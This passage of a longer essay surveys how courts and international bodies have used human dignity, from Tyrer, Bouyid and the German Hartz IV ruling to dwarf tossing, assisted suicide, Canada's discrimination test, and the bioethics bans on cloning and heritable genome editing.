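In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that birching a fifteen-year-old boy was degrading, though not torture or inhuman. A court on the Isle of Man had sentenced him to three strokes for assaulting another pupil. Two policemen held him over a table, with his trousers and underpants down, while a third beat him. His skin was sore for about ten days. The European Court reasoned that he had been "treated as an object in the power of the authorities", which was an assault on his dignity even though it did him no lasting physical harm.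 It found the punishment degrading even though it took place in private and many islanders believed it deterred crime. Tyrer had tried to withdraw his complaint before the ruling, but the Convention's officials refused to drop it because the issue was of general importance.

*Bouyid v Belgium* (2015) concerned much less force. Two brothers complained that Brussels police officers had slapped them in the face, once each, on separate occasions. A chamber of seven judges unanimously found no violation, reasoning that an isolated slap by an exasperated officer was not serious enough. The Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, disagreed by fourteen votes to three. It held that when police officers have someone under their control, any force that the person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary diminishes human dignity and in principle violates Article 3. It considered a slap especially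 demeaning because the face expresses a person's individuality. The dissenters feared that the court was trivialising a provision meant for grave abuses. The resulting rule is easy to apply, but the judges disagreed about whether dignity required it.

South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty for murder in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), a case about two men who had killed four people during a robbery. All eleven judges found the penalty unconstitutional, and each wrote an opinion. Several appealed to *ubuntu*, an African idea that people have their humanity through their relations with one another. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, quoted the German life imprisonment judgment's rule against turning an offender into an object of crime prevention. He also reasoned that police may shoot a hostage-taker to save the hostage, but a prisoner awaiting execution is already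 helpless and threatens nobody. German judges later made a similar distinction for aircraft.

South Africa's interim constitution allowed parliament to limit any right, including dignity, if it could justify the limit. The state argued that executions deter murderers and that most South Africans wanted them. Chaskalson replied that nobody had shown that hanging deters people better than long imprisonment, and that a court guided by public opinion could not protect people the public despised. Dignity can therefore pass the test of priority without being absolute, since the state needed a very strong justification to limit it and could not produce one.

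### What made these rules enforceable

Each ruling protects identifiable people: the passengers on a plane, a man in a cell, a boy subjected to corporal punishment. Each complaint concerns a discrete act by a public authority, so judges can order the authority to stop or strike down the law that permits the act. None of the victims agreed to the treatment. When the facts are this clear, judges rarely have to decide whether dignity rests on Kant's philosophy or on Genesis. They have had more trouble when people do consent, as with dwarf-tossing and assisted suicide.

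Dignity changed the outcome in the German and Strasbourg cases, even though more ordinary rights also applied. The passengers had a right to life, but German law allows statutes to limit that right, and dignity removed this excuse. In Strasbourg, bodily integrity covered the slap, but the first chamber thought it too slight to matter. Dignity lowered the threshold for a complaint. It added least in South Africa, where the constitution listed life, dignity and freedom from cruel punishment separately and the judges relied on all three.

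### A minimum for taking part

Poverty does not fit this pattern, because there may be no official who has done anything to the poor person, and it is hard to say when the harm began. In 2010 the German court nevertheless derived a right to a subsistence minimum from dignity together with the constitutional principle of the social welfare state.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* concerned "Hartz IV", the basic benefit for people out of work. From 2005 it paid a single adult in western Germany €345 a month, plus housing and heating. The court held that the state must secure the means for physical existence and for "a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life", because human beings necessarily live in relationships with others. People in need must have a legal claim to these means, rather than being left to charity.

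Lepsius read the aircraft judgment as a sign that constitutional duties to protect were disappearing, and he hoped they were. Four years later, the same panel of the court based a new right on the state's duty to protect dignity "in positive terms". The duty applied even though no state official had caused the claimants' poverty.

Germany's constitution does not specify the amount of welfare benefits in euros, and the Federal Constitutional Court refused to set one. The judges asked only whether the amount was evidently insufficient. They found that it was not, then examined how the government had arrived at it. The court's press summary, *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book* (2010), sets out four questions: whether parliament aimed at an existence in line with human dignity, chose a suitable method, established the facts, and followed its own method with plausible figures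 at every stage.

The government had sensibly started with a survey of spending by the poorest fifth of single households, excluding those on social assistance. It then deducted spending on unnecessary items, such as furs, tailor-made clothes and gliders, without checking whether poor households had bought any. It left out all spending on education without giving a reason. It set the rate for children under fourteen at 60 per cent of the adult rate without working out what children need, and so overlooked schoolbooks and calculators. The judges gave parliament until the end of the year to redo the calculation. In the meantime, people with unavoidable recurring needs that the flat rate did not cover could claim the extra money directly under the constitution.

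This is a weaker kind of protection than the passengers received, because Parliament could satisfy the judgment by improving its calculations without paying more. When claimants challenged the new rates, the court upheld the revised method in 2014, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*, a summary by a network of human rights groups. But the government now had to be able to explain how it had calculated a benefit that about 6.7 million people were receiving. The court also enforced a limit on the amount itself. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*, the Federal Constitutional Court found that cash benefits for asylum seekers were evidently insufficient because they had not risen since 1993. It stressed that the minimum is a human right, so it does not depend on citizenship.

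Of all these rules, the subsistence minimum comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment. It applies even when no one has humiliated or attacked anybody, it covers a whole class of people, and it treats taking part in political life as something dignity requires. But it guarantees only the money needed to take part, such as the bus fare to a public meeting, so a person could receive the full amount even if public meetings no longer influenced anything.

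## Where have courts disagreed about what dignity requires?

Unlike the passengers, prisoners and claimants in the German cases, Manuel Wackenheim did not want the protection that dignity gave him. In July 1991 Wackenheim, a 24-year-old Frenchman with dwarfism, took a job with a company that staged "dwarf tossing" in discotheques. He wore padding, and customers picked him up by a handle and threw him onto an airbed. He had been unemployed and lonely before, and now he earned 20,000 francs a month, roughly €3,000.

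That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one of the shows, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence soon banned another. Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won. The court in Marseille thought the show did not offend human dignity. The court in Versailles held that, even if it did, a mayor needed a special local reason to stop it.

In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reversed both rulings. French mayors may act to protect public order, which until then had mostly meant safety, quiet and public health. The court added respect for human dignity. It reasoned that the show violated dignity by its nature because it used a disabled person as a projectile and presented him to the public as disabled. It made no difference that he took part freely, for pay and in protective clothing.

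Patrick Frydman, the independent adviser who recommended this result to the judges, gave fuller reasons in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995). He admitted that Wackenheim's case gave him pause. The interior minister had urged mayors to ban the shows but could not readily offer Wackenheim a job in the police, which had a minimum height. But Frydman thought that an absolute principle could not depend on each person's view of it. He added that the law already protects people from themselves by requiring seat belts, and that one man's gain should not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. The national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows.

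The comparison with seat belts is weak because a seat belt protects drivers from an injury they don't want, whereas Wackenheim wanted to be thrown and already had padding. The argument that the show harms other people with dwarfism is much better, and it doesn't depend on protecting Wackenheim from himself. If drunken customers learn to treat people with dwarfism as objects, people who never agreed to such treatment will suffer. But that argument concerns the show's effects, and the Conseil d'État did not rely on it.

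Wackenheim then complained to the United Nations that the ban itself was an affront to his dignity. He said that there was no work for people like him in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. France replied that the ban upheld his dignity. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee found against him. It declared most of his complaints inadmissible and examined only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It held that the ban did not, because only they could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban to be necessary for public order, including considerations of dignity. The Committee did not explain why France's view of Wackenheim's dignity should prevail over his own.

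*“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency. But Wackenheim appealed to dignity too, so the two sides also disagreed about what dignity means.

Frydman foresaw that mayors might abuse the new power. He noted that ideas of dignity change, as in 1924, when the Conseil d'État let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". He trusted the judges to keep the idea narrow as they dealt with each new kind of show. In January 2014 they applied it to speech, letting the authorities ban a show by the comedian Dieudonné because of the risk of serious attacks on dignity and other values. The textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls the order controversial. The 1995 ruling has become a landmark of French law. Morsang-sur-Orge helped to organise a conference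 for its thirtieth anniversary, and the town's *Programme des Entretiens de Morsang sur Orge* (2025) credits the ruling with giving public order an "immaterial" dimension.

### A laser game in Bonn

It was clear whose dignity was at stake in the French case, but less clear in a German one. In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired beams of light from imitation sub-machine guns at sensors on the walls and on one another's jackets. The police authority forbade Omega to let people "play at killing" each other and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for every game.

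Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* reprints the resulting judgment, including the German courts' reasoning. The Federal Administrative Court accepted that nobody in the laserdrome degraded an opponent, but held that the game still violated dignity by awakening or strengthening in players an attitude that denies each person's right to respect. It also held that players could not waive dignity for entertainment. This extends the idea well beyond the hijacked aircraft case, because no particular person was wronged.

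Omega argued that the ban broke European rules on free trade in services, because its equipment came from a British company that sold the same game lawfully in the United Kingdom. The European Court of Justice's *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004) summarises the court's ruling that Germany could restrict this trade because of an idea of dignity that other member states did not share. Dignity is a general principle of European law, and member states need not agree on how to protect it. The ban was also limited, because Omega could still let people shoot at the walls.

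McCrudden reads the judgment as a rare admission by a court that dignity means different things in different countries. But the judges said only that countries may protect dignity in different ways and to different degrees. They found it lawful for Germany to treat the game as a violation of human dignity and for Britain to allow it as a hobby.

### Choosing how to die

Diane Pretty, an Englishwoman with motor neurone disease, feared suffocating in its last stages. She could no longer kill herself without help, and her husband was willing to give it if the authorities promised not to prosecute him. English law punished helping with a suicide, though not suicide itself. Pretty said that choosing the time and manner of her death would let her keep her dignity.

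In *Pretty v. The United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Pretty's rights. The judges agreed that respect for dignity and freedom is the very essence of the European Convention, and that personal autonomy should guide how they read the right to private life. But they held that Britain could keep its ban on assisted suicide to protect others who might be more vulnerable than she was. The legal scholar Susan Millns, in *Death, Dignity and Discrimination* (2002), thought the case showed how hard it is to express a claim to die with dignity in the language of European human rights.

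Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2020) reached a very different result when it struck down a law that made it a crime to offer assisted suicide as a professional service. Parliament had passed the law five years earlier, and the law professor Collings notes that it did not cover individual doctors who helped their own patients. The court combined the right to develop one's personality freely with the guarantee of dignity, and derived from both a right to choose one's own death and to accept help from anyone willing to give it. This right doesn't depend on illness or on whether others find the person's reasons good, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help. Parliament may still punish forms of assistance that endanger people's autonomy, but it must leave them a real possibility of finding help, and the ban had left almost none.

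These cases illustrate a recurring distinction between dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint. Dignity as empowerment protects a person's own choices, and in the German judgment it protects even the choice to die. Dignity as constraint limits what people may choose, even for themselves, as in the French ban on dwarf tossing. A single constitution can produce both. Under the same dignity clause, Germans may pay an association to help them die, but people in Bonn could not pay Omega to play laser tag. Germany's Federal Administrative Court also once held that peep shows violated the dignity of the women who worked in them, whatever the women thought, although McCrudden notes that a later decision did not take this approach.

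*Pretty* is a less clear example of constraint than it first seems, because the judges held only that Britain was free to forbid assisted suicide, not that dignity forbids it. Millns, whom McCrudden quotes, thought the judges had placed the dignity of humanity in general above that of the woman in front of them, but their ruling left the British parliament free to legalise assisted suicide. A country can obey both this judgment and the German one by allowing assisted suicide with safeguards. The Strasbourg judges were also setting a minimum for dozens of countries, which gave them a reason for caution that the German judges lacked.

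Germans have had difficulty using the new right. *Germany 2020*, an account by the campaign group Australian Care Alliance, reports that in February 2022 an appeal court held that the national drug regulator did not have to approve lethal drugs for suicide. In July 2023 parliament rejected two bills to regulate access. So people can invoke the right against a state that punishes those who help them, but the right has not obliged the state to supply the drugs.

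### Canada's experiment with a dignity test

Canadian judges tried to use dignity to decide what counts as discrimination. Laws routinely treat people differently, for example by setting a minimum age for driving, so judges need a way to identify which distinctions are unjust. Canada's Supreme Court was badly split over how to do this in the mid-1990s. In *Law v Canada* (1999), it unanimously held that a distinction discriminates if it demeans people's dignity by treating them as less capable or less worthy than others.

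Nancy Law was thirty when her husband died. The state refused her a survivor's pension because she was under thirty-five, had no dependent children and was not disabled. To decide whether this demeaned her, the judges looked at four factors: whether people like her had suffered earlier disadvantage, whether the rule fitted their real circumstances, whether it was meant to help people who were worse off, and how important the lost benefit was. They concluded that it did not demean her, because it was not insulting to assume that younger widows would find it easier to support themselves in the long run.

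The test was attractive because it explained what is wrong with discrimination without committing judges to a theory of how society should distribute wealth. It also required judges to take the point of view of a reasonable person in the claimant's situation, so that they would not decide a case solely on the claimant's hurt feelings or from their own detached perspective.

In practice, judges' own views often determined what dignity required. In *Gosselin v Quebec* (2002), a woman living in poverty challenged a scheme that paid welfare recipients under thirty less than they needed to escape poverty, unless they joined a work or training programme. The majority found no discrimination. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that the scheme encouraged self-sufficiency, autonomy and self-respect, "the stuff and substance of essential human dignity".

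The court gave up the test in *R v Kapp* (2008), in which mostly non-Indigenous fishers complained that three Indigenous groups had received an exclusive right to fish for salmon for 24 hours. The judges upheld the arrangement and explained the problems with the test since 1999. They wrote that dignity was "an abstract and subjective notion" that judges had found confusing and difficult to apply, even with the four factors. It had also become an extra burden on claimants, "rather than the philosophical enhancement it was intended to be". People who had already shown that a law treated them worse on grounds such as age or sex also had to show that it demeaned them. The judges still regarded dignity as a value behind the right to equality, but no longer required claimants to prove that a law had violated it.

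This is probably the best evidence in the case law that dignity can fail the test of determinacy, because the judges who reached that conclusion had designed the rule themselves and applied it for nine years. It also complicates the test of added content, because dignity did add something to equality here, but it was an obstacle for the people equality was supposed to protect.

### What judges share

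McCrudden concludes that judges around the world accept the minimum core but share little beyond it. He finds judges using dignity to support both sides of the same disputes. In 1975 the German Constitutional Court used dignity to strengthen the protection of the foetus against the woman's freedom. In 1993 the court also gave weight to the woman's dignity, and balanced the two. Hungary's judges left it to parliament to decide whether a foetus counts as a human person at all. Canadian judges have upheld bans on hate speech to protect the dignity of its targets, an argument that McCrudden thinks would fail in the United States Supreme Court.

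He is candid about the weaknesses of this evidence. Constitutions use different words, so their judges may differ because of the texts. Most of his examples are hard cases, in which one would expect disagreement, and a few may just be eccentric. (One Israeli judge worried that wrestling alligators in front of tourists humiliated the alligators.)

If judges do not agree about dignity, why do they keep using it? McCrudden's answer is that it helps them with three awkward parts of their job:

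- **Comparing values that have no common measure.** When squatters in Port Elizabeth resisted eviction, South African judges had to weigh a right to property against a right to housing. They treated both as matters of dignity and asked which outcome would serve it better. The squatters stayed.
- **Adapting universal rights to local history.** Hungary's judges used dignity to break with communist law, and gave it a much more individualistic meaning than the German judges from whom they had borrowed it.
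- **Finding rights that the text leaves out.** Israel's Basic Law on human dignity does not mention equality or freedom of religion, because the parties in parliament could not agree to include them. The Supreme Court derived both from dignity anyway.

McCrudden offers this to explain the word's popularity, not to defend it. He says critics may see a smokescreen behind which judges make moral choices without admitting it. The Israeli example also raises a question about democracy, since the judges supplied what the legislators had deliberately left out.

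Paolo Carozza, an American law professor who was then president of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, replied in the same journal. Carozza (2008) accepts that judges contradict one another about abortion, assisted dying and hate speech, but thinks it would be astonishing if they agreed, because their societies disagree too. He says courts have been much more coherent about the death penalty. And in many countries the urgent problems are still torture, disappearances and police killings, where even the minimum core of dignity matters a great deal to the victims, though people notice its value less where the law already takes it for granted.

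He also has a different idea of what agreement should look like. General principles always need to be given a specific form in each place, which the natural law tradition calls *determinatio*. Reason may require every country to choose a side of the road for driving, for example, but it doesn't determine which side. Dignity can likewise gain its content case by case, and two countries can settle on different rules that are both faithful to it. Carozza adds that McCrudden's three uses all depend on dignity's meaning something, because a judge cannot settle a conflict between property and housing by appealing to a word with no content.

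*Determinatio* fits the laserdrome case well, because Britain and Germany can both respect human beings while disagreeing about toy guns. It fits abortion badly, because a foetus either has human dignity or does not, and a country that gets this wrong has done more than choose a different acceptable rule. Carozza acknowledges that when people disagree about dignity, one side may simply be mistaken. Sixteenth-century Spaniards debated whether the native peoples of the Americas were fully rational, and their lack of consensus did not affect those peoples' dignity. Carozza is right, but his point does not help a judge who has to decide before the disagreement is resolved.

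The core of dignity is also more open to dispute than Carozza suggests. He quotes President George W. Bush, who in 2006 objected to a rule of the Geneva Conventions against "outrages upon human dignity" because it was "wide open to interpretation". Bush was discussing the treatment of detainees held by the United States, which is very close to the centre of what dignity is supposed to cover. Carozza uses the quotation to show that rich democracies need the core too. It also shows that a government can call the core vague when it becomes inconvenient, and that a list of forbidden acts would leave less room to do so.

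### Dignity or paternalism?

Some of these disputes are about paternalism, or whether the state may overrule people's choices for their own good. People have the same argument about motorcycle helmets without mentioning dignity. Imagining the same acts without consent shows which disputes are of this kind. If the discotheque's customers had thrown Wackenheim against his will, the judges in Marseille would surely have agreed with the Conseil d'État that they had violated his dignity. If Pretty's husband had killed her against her will, any court in Europe would have readily found a violation. So the two sides largely agree about what a violation is, but disagree about whether consent removes it.

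Paternalism explains only part of the disagreement, even in the cases about consent. The German courts say that dignity belongs to humankind as well as to each person, so nobody can waive it alone. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum core, under which worth belongs to every human being, not to the species, and the state exists for individuals. A state that takes away a man's livelihood to protect an idea of humanity comes uncomfortably close to treating him as existing for the state. It avoids this problem if it acts to protect other people with dwarfism from contempt, because they are individuals too.

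The remaining disputes would still arise in the thought experiment, because nobody in the cases on abortion, hate speech or Canadian pensions had waived anything. The judges in those cases disagreed about dignity itself, either about who has it or about what counts as disrespect.

The cases about consent are more instructive for lawmakers. Even if nearly everyone agrees that a practice would be degrading if the state forced it on people, that does not justify a ban when adults choose it. Supporters of a ban have to show that the choice was not free or that it harms someone else. Britain could defend its law against Diane Pretty's challenge by pointing to other people whom the law protected. France could have made a similar case against Wackenheim's show, but its highest administrative court thought that dignity made this unnecessary.

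## What happened when bioethics used dignity to limit technology?

Nobody can consent to being cloned or to having their genes edited before birth, so consent cannot determine whether to allow either practice. In the late 1990s, governments relied on dignity to ban both before anyone had done either to a human. Bioethics is therefore the closest precedent for using dignity to limit AI.

### Three texts from the 1990s

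In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. That November the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997). It bans one practice by name, the reproductive cloning of human beings, as contrary to human dignity. It says only that germ-line interventions, which change genes that descendants inherit, "could be" contrary to dignity, and UNESCO's bioethics committee was to study them. The declaration is a moral commitment and does not legally bind states.

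The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) does bind the states that ratify it. It is usually known as the Oviedo Convention, after the Spanish city where states first signed it. Much of it concerns ordinary medicine and requires doctors to get consent. But several of its bans apply even if everyone involved agrees:

- Nobody may modify human genes with the aim of changing the genes of descendants.
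- Nobody may create human embryos for research.
- Nobody may make money from the human body or its parts as such.
- Nobody may use fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex.
- Employers may not have job applicants tested for a risk of genetic disease, unless the test serves the applicant's own health.

The ban on changing descendants' genes applies only when that change is the aim. The drafters' commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), allows chemotherapy that happens to alter a patient's eggs or sperm, because the doctor is trying to cure a cancer. Laboratories may also edit eggs and sperm, with approval, if nobody will use them to have a child.

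The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) came less than a year after the news about Dolly. The journalist Laurance reported in *The Independent* that nineteen countries signed it on the first day. It prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", and defines "genetically identical" as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus, so a few mutations would not exempt a clone from the ban. States may not make the exceptions that the main convention sometimes allows, such as those for public health. The ban is not absolute, however, because any state can leave the protocol with three months' notice or a little more.

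The drafters could not agree on who counts as a "human being", so they left the definition to each country's law. The Netherlands took the term to mean someone who has been born.

### The dignity of a species

Earlier human rights texts attribute dignity to each person. The Oviedo Convention's preamble calls for respect for people as members of "the human species" as well as individuals, and the commentary warns that genetics could endanger the species itself. UNESCO's declaration describes the human genome as, in a symbolic sense, "the heritage of humanity". These later texts suggest species dignity, a worth that belongs to humankind as a whole and that someone could violate without wronging any particular person. German judges relied on a similar idea when they banned the laser game in Bonn.

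The idea of dignity is useful to opponents of cloning because it is hard to say whom cloning wrongs. A cloned child would not exist without cloning, so she can hardly complain that it made her worse off, unless her life is terrible.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) tries to explain how cloning wrongs the individual. It mainly argues that cloning makes the child an instrument, as it might if parents ordered a copy of a son who had died. But parents have always had children for doubtful reasons, such as needing an heir for the farm, and the law does not stop them. The drafters also wanted the ban to cover any case in which cloning did not make the child an instrument, so they added a second argument, that people have an interest in genes that nobody else chose for them. They thought a random mixture of genes was likely to leave a person freer than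 a predetermined one.

That is doubtful as stated, since a random gene for short-sightedness limits a person exactly as much as a chosen one. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later put the point better. He argued that people whose parents designed them may find it hard to see themselves as directing their own lives or as their parents' equals, because their parents made a decision about them that they can never undo or make about their parents in return. This argument concerns relations between people and does not require the species to have a dignity of its own.

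It is also unclear what species dignity protects. The human genome constantly changes on its own, as UNESCO's declaration acknowledges, so change itself cannot be the wrong. The commentary on the Oviedo Convention identifies a more specific fear, that someone might produce "entire groups endowed with particular characteristics and required qualities". If that divided people into a designed class and an ordinary one, it would threaten everyone's equal standing. The minimum core already rules out such a division, just as it rules out aristocratic rank.

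### How the United Nations split over cloning

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to work towards a treaty against reproductive cloning. The British charity Progress Educational Trust reported in *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* that all the member states could have agreed on such a treaty. But they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it within days to obtain stem cells. Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries wanted a treaty against both kinds of cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow research cloning.

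Neither side won the UN debate over a treaty against reproductive cloning. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The UN's *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002, updated until 2005) records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79. The General Assembly shortened the delay to a year, but by the end of 2004 delegates had given up on a treaty and were negotiating a nonbinding declaration.

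The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to ban all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the ban covers all human cloning, or "to the extent that", which leaves each government to decide which types are incompatible with dignity.

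The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises the positions delegates had explained three weeks earlier in the Assembly's legal committee. Britain called reproductive cloning an "abhorrent prospect" but voted against the text because it might also condemn research. Sweden also voted against it, although its delegate thought reproductive cloning violated human dignity. The American delegate said nobody should produce a human life to destroy it for another's benefit, which is close to the German object formula. Japan's delegate said his country would go on to clone embryos for research "while fully respecting human dignity". Belgium tried to replace the ambiguous clause and lost by 55 votes to 52.

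The vote count only roughly reflects what governments believed. Canada and Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a declaration without legal force. Russia voted yes but hoped that states would permit research.

Both camps appealed to dignity and agreed that nobody should treat a human being as raw material. They disagreed about whether an embryo a few days old is a human being in the relevant sense. The principle of dignity cannot be used to settle that question, because applying it requires an answer first. The 1998 protocol had avoided the problem by letting each country define "human being". The UN negotiators tried to settle the question and could not agree on a treaty as a result.

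Research cloning became less important because of a scientific advance. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and it did the same with human cells a year later. Many laboratories then had little reason to clone embryos. Meanwhile, events had borne out one of the declaration's less philosophical clauses, which calls on states to prevent the exploitation of women, who have to supply the eggs. Within a year of the declaration, investigators found that a celebrated South Korean cloning laboratory had used eggs from paid women and from its own junior staff, and had faked its results.

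### A patent on brain cells

Courts must rule on a case even when people disagree about embryos. In 1997 Oliver Brüstle, a German scientist, applied for a patent on a way of making immature nerve cells from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent. The courts needed to know what a 1998 EU law meant by ruling out patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes".

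In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V.* (2011), the European Court of Justice wrote that it was not its task to consider medical or ethical questions. It then reasoned that "embryo" must have a wide meaning, because the legislators had wanted to exclude patents wherever respect for human dignity could be affected. The term covers every fertilised human egg, as well as unfertilised eggs that scientists have made to divide, if they can begin to develop as an embryo does. An invention is unpatentable if it requires anyone to destroy an embryo, even if this happens long beforehand or the patent application does not mention it.

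When it was unclear who has dignity, the judges in effect erred on the side of protection. That is defensible for patents, where a mistake costs inventors money, but it would be much harder to defend in abortion law, where a mistake could take away women's freedom. The judges also had a commercial reason to impose one definition of an embryo on all member states, since inventors would otherwise seek patents wherever the definition was narrowest. In 2014 the court corrected part of its ruling and accepted that an unfertilised egg is not an embryo if it cannot develop into a human being.

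The judgment gives embryos limited protection. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so scientists who are refused one may still do the research if national law allows it, and competitors may copy their work without paying. The ruling does remove one financial reason to destroy embryos, and it is easy to enforce because officials decide whether to grant each patent.

### Macklin and Pinker against dignity

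In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is "a useless concept in medical ethics". She argued that appeals to dignity either restate a more precise principle, which makes them redundant, or are just slogans. For instance, people who speak of dying with dignity usually want patients to control their own treatment, which is autonomy. Doctors who protect dignity by keeping records confidential or refusing to discriminate are showing respect for persons, which medical ethics already requires.

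Macklin also considered medical students who practise procedures on patients who have just died. A corpse has no autonomy to respect, so the objection to this practice seems to rest on dignity. She argued that the real concern is how the relatives would feel. That does not fully explain the objection, because many people would object even if the patient had no relatives.

Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), repeated her argument and added three of his own. He argued that dignity is relative, because people disagree about what is undignified. Leon Kass, who had chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, disapproved of licking ice cream in the street, which most people are happy to do. Pinker also called dignity fungible, because people trade it for other goods, as they do when they agree to a colonoscopy. Finally, he argued that dignity can be harmful, since dictators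 demand respect for theirs and governments have punished blasphemers to protect the dignity of a creed. Pinker thought that autonomy was enough, and that appeals to dignity were delaying treatments that could help millions of people.

All three charges are about status dignity, or just decorum. A patient having a colonoscopy looks undignified but keeps her intrinsic worth, and a doctor who respects that worth will ask for her consent and close the door. Someone who believes in intrinsic dignity can agree with everything Pinker wrote about dictators. Kass's remarks about ice cream do not help his case against cloning, and Pinker fairly criticizes writers who move from one sense of dignity to the other, treating their distaste for a practice as if it had the authority of a principle against slavery.

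Pinker also conceded that others may suffer if people who give up their own dignity make onlookers callous, and he mentioned dwarf tossing as a possible example. But he wanted evidence of this harm before anyone passed a law, whereas France's highest administrative court had ruled on dwarf tossing without asking for any.

### What dignity adds

Pinker was reviewing *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), a 555-page collection of essays that the President's Council on Bioethics had commissioned partly because of criticism like Macklin's. Its contributors do not agree on a definition, and some are sceptics. One chapter takes up Macklin's challenge by looking at seriously ill patients, whose treatment raises questions beyond whether staff follow their instructions.

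The philosopher Linda Barclay later developed a similar reply, which BioEdge summarises. Hospital staff can obtain consent for every procedure and still be rude to poor or homeless patients, ignore their privacy and treat them as inferiors. These patients keep their autonomy, but the staff have not treated them with dignity. Macklin could answer that the staff have failed to show respect for persons. But if respect for persons includes all of this, it is another name for dignity and no more precise.

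Griffiths argued in *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker* (2008) that autonomy is no more straightforward than dignity, the concept Pinker wanted it to replace. Someone who sells a kidney to pay off a loan shark has made a choice, but people who believe in autonomy will disagree about whether it was free.

Organ sales are probably the best example of dignity adding something to autonomy and safety. Suppose a healthy adult with no debts wants to sell a kidney for a good price. She consents, and the operation is as safe as those the hospital performs on unpaid donors every week. Autonomy and safety give no reason to stop her, yet the Oviedo Convention forbids the sale, though it would let her donate the kidney. Kant's distinction between price and dignity explains the difference. He thought it wrong even to sell a tooth for transplanting into someone else, and not quite blameless to sell one's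 hair. The convention's drafters exempted hair and nails from the ban.

Critics reply that the ban on kidney sales leaves the seller poorer and the patient on dialysis. They also ask why selling a kidney is worse than selling thirty years of labour in a mine, which may do the body more harm. Defenders have a stronger argument when they consider the effects on other people. Once kidneys have a market price, a lender can treat them as security and a benefits office can ask why a claimant hasn't sold one. People who never wanted to sell would then have to justify keeping their own organs. Dignity can therefore add something to autonomy here, most defensibly when it protects people other than the one who consents.

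### Dignity on both sides of genome editing

The Oviedo Convention's ban on changing descendants' genes was mostly theoretical until about 2012, when a new technique called CRISPR made editing cheap and fairly precise. According to *Heritable human genome editing*, UNESCO's bioethics committee called in 2015 for a moratorium on heritable editing and suggested that it might violate dignity, above all if parents wanted to enhance a child. In *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said the practice crosses a line that people regard as ethically inviolable. Twenty-nine states had ratified the convention by then.

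Others think dignity gives no good reason for a ban. Two of Rueda's co-authors on AI had already reached this conclusion about genetics, as Rueda and colleagues mention. Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in 2019 that nobody can show that gene editing violates dignity without first establishing what dignity is. A year later, Seppe Segers and Heidi Mertes examined whether editing violates human dignity or reinforces it, since people claim both.

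Each side can have a point, depending on why parents want to edit an embryo. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, all their children would inherit it, so choosing among embryos would not help. If editing were safe, a doctor who corrected the gene would be acting for the child's sake, and the child could hardly object later to having healthy lungs. This looks more like respect for her dignity than a violation of it. Habermas's argument does not count against such an edit, because he accepted that parents may presume a child's agreement to avoiding a grave illness. His argument has more force if the parents want a taller child or a better violinist, because they would then be imposing their own plan on the child.

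The convention forbids heritable genetic changes both for enhancement and for preventing serious disease. Dignity gives a reason to forbid enhancement that would still apply however much the technique improved. Safety is the better reason to forbid changes meant to prevent serious disease, because an error could affect every cell of the child's body and her descendants might inherit it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, mostly because the experiment was dangerous, secret and medically unnecessary, and because he had not properly informed the parents. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China was never bound by the Oviedo Convention, but in 2021 it made implanting an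 edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime.

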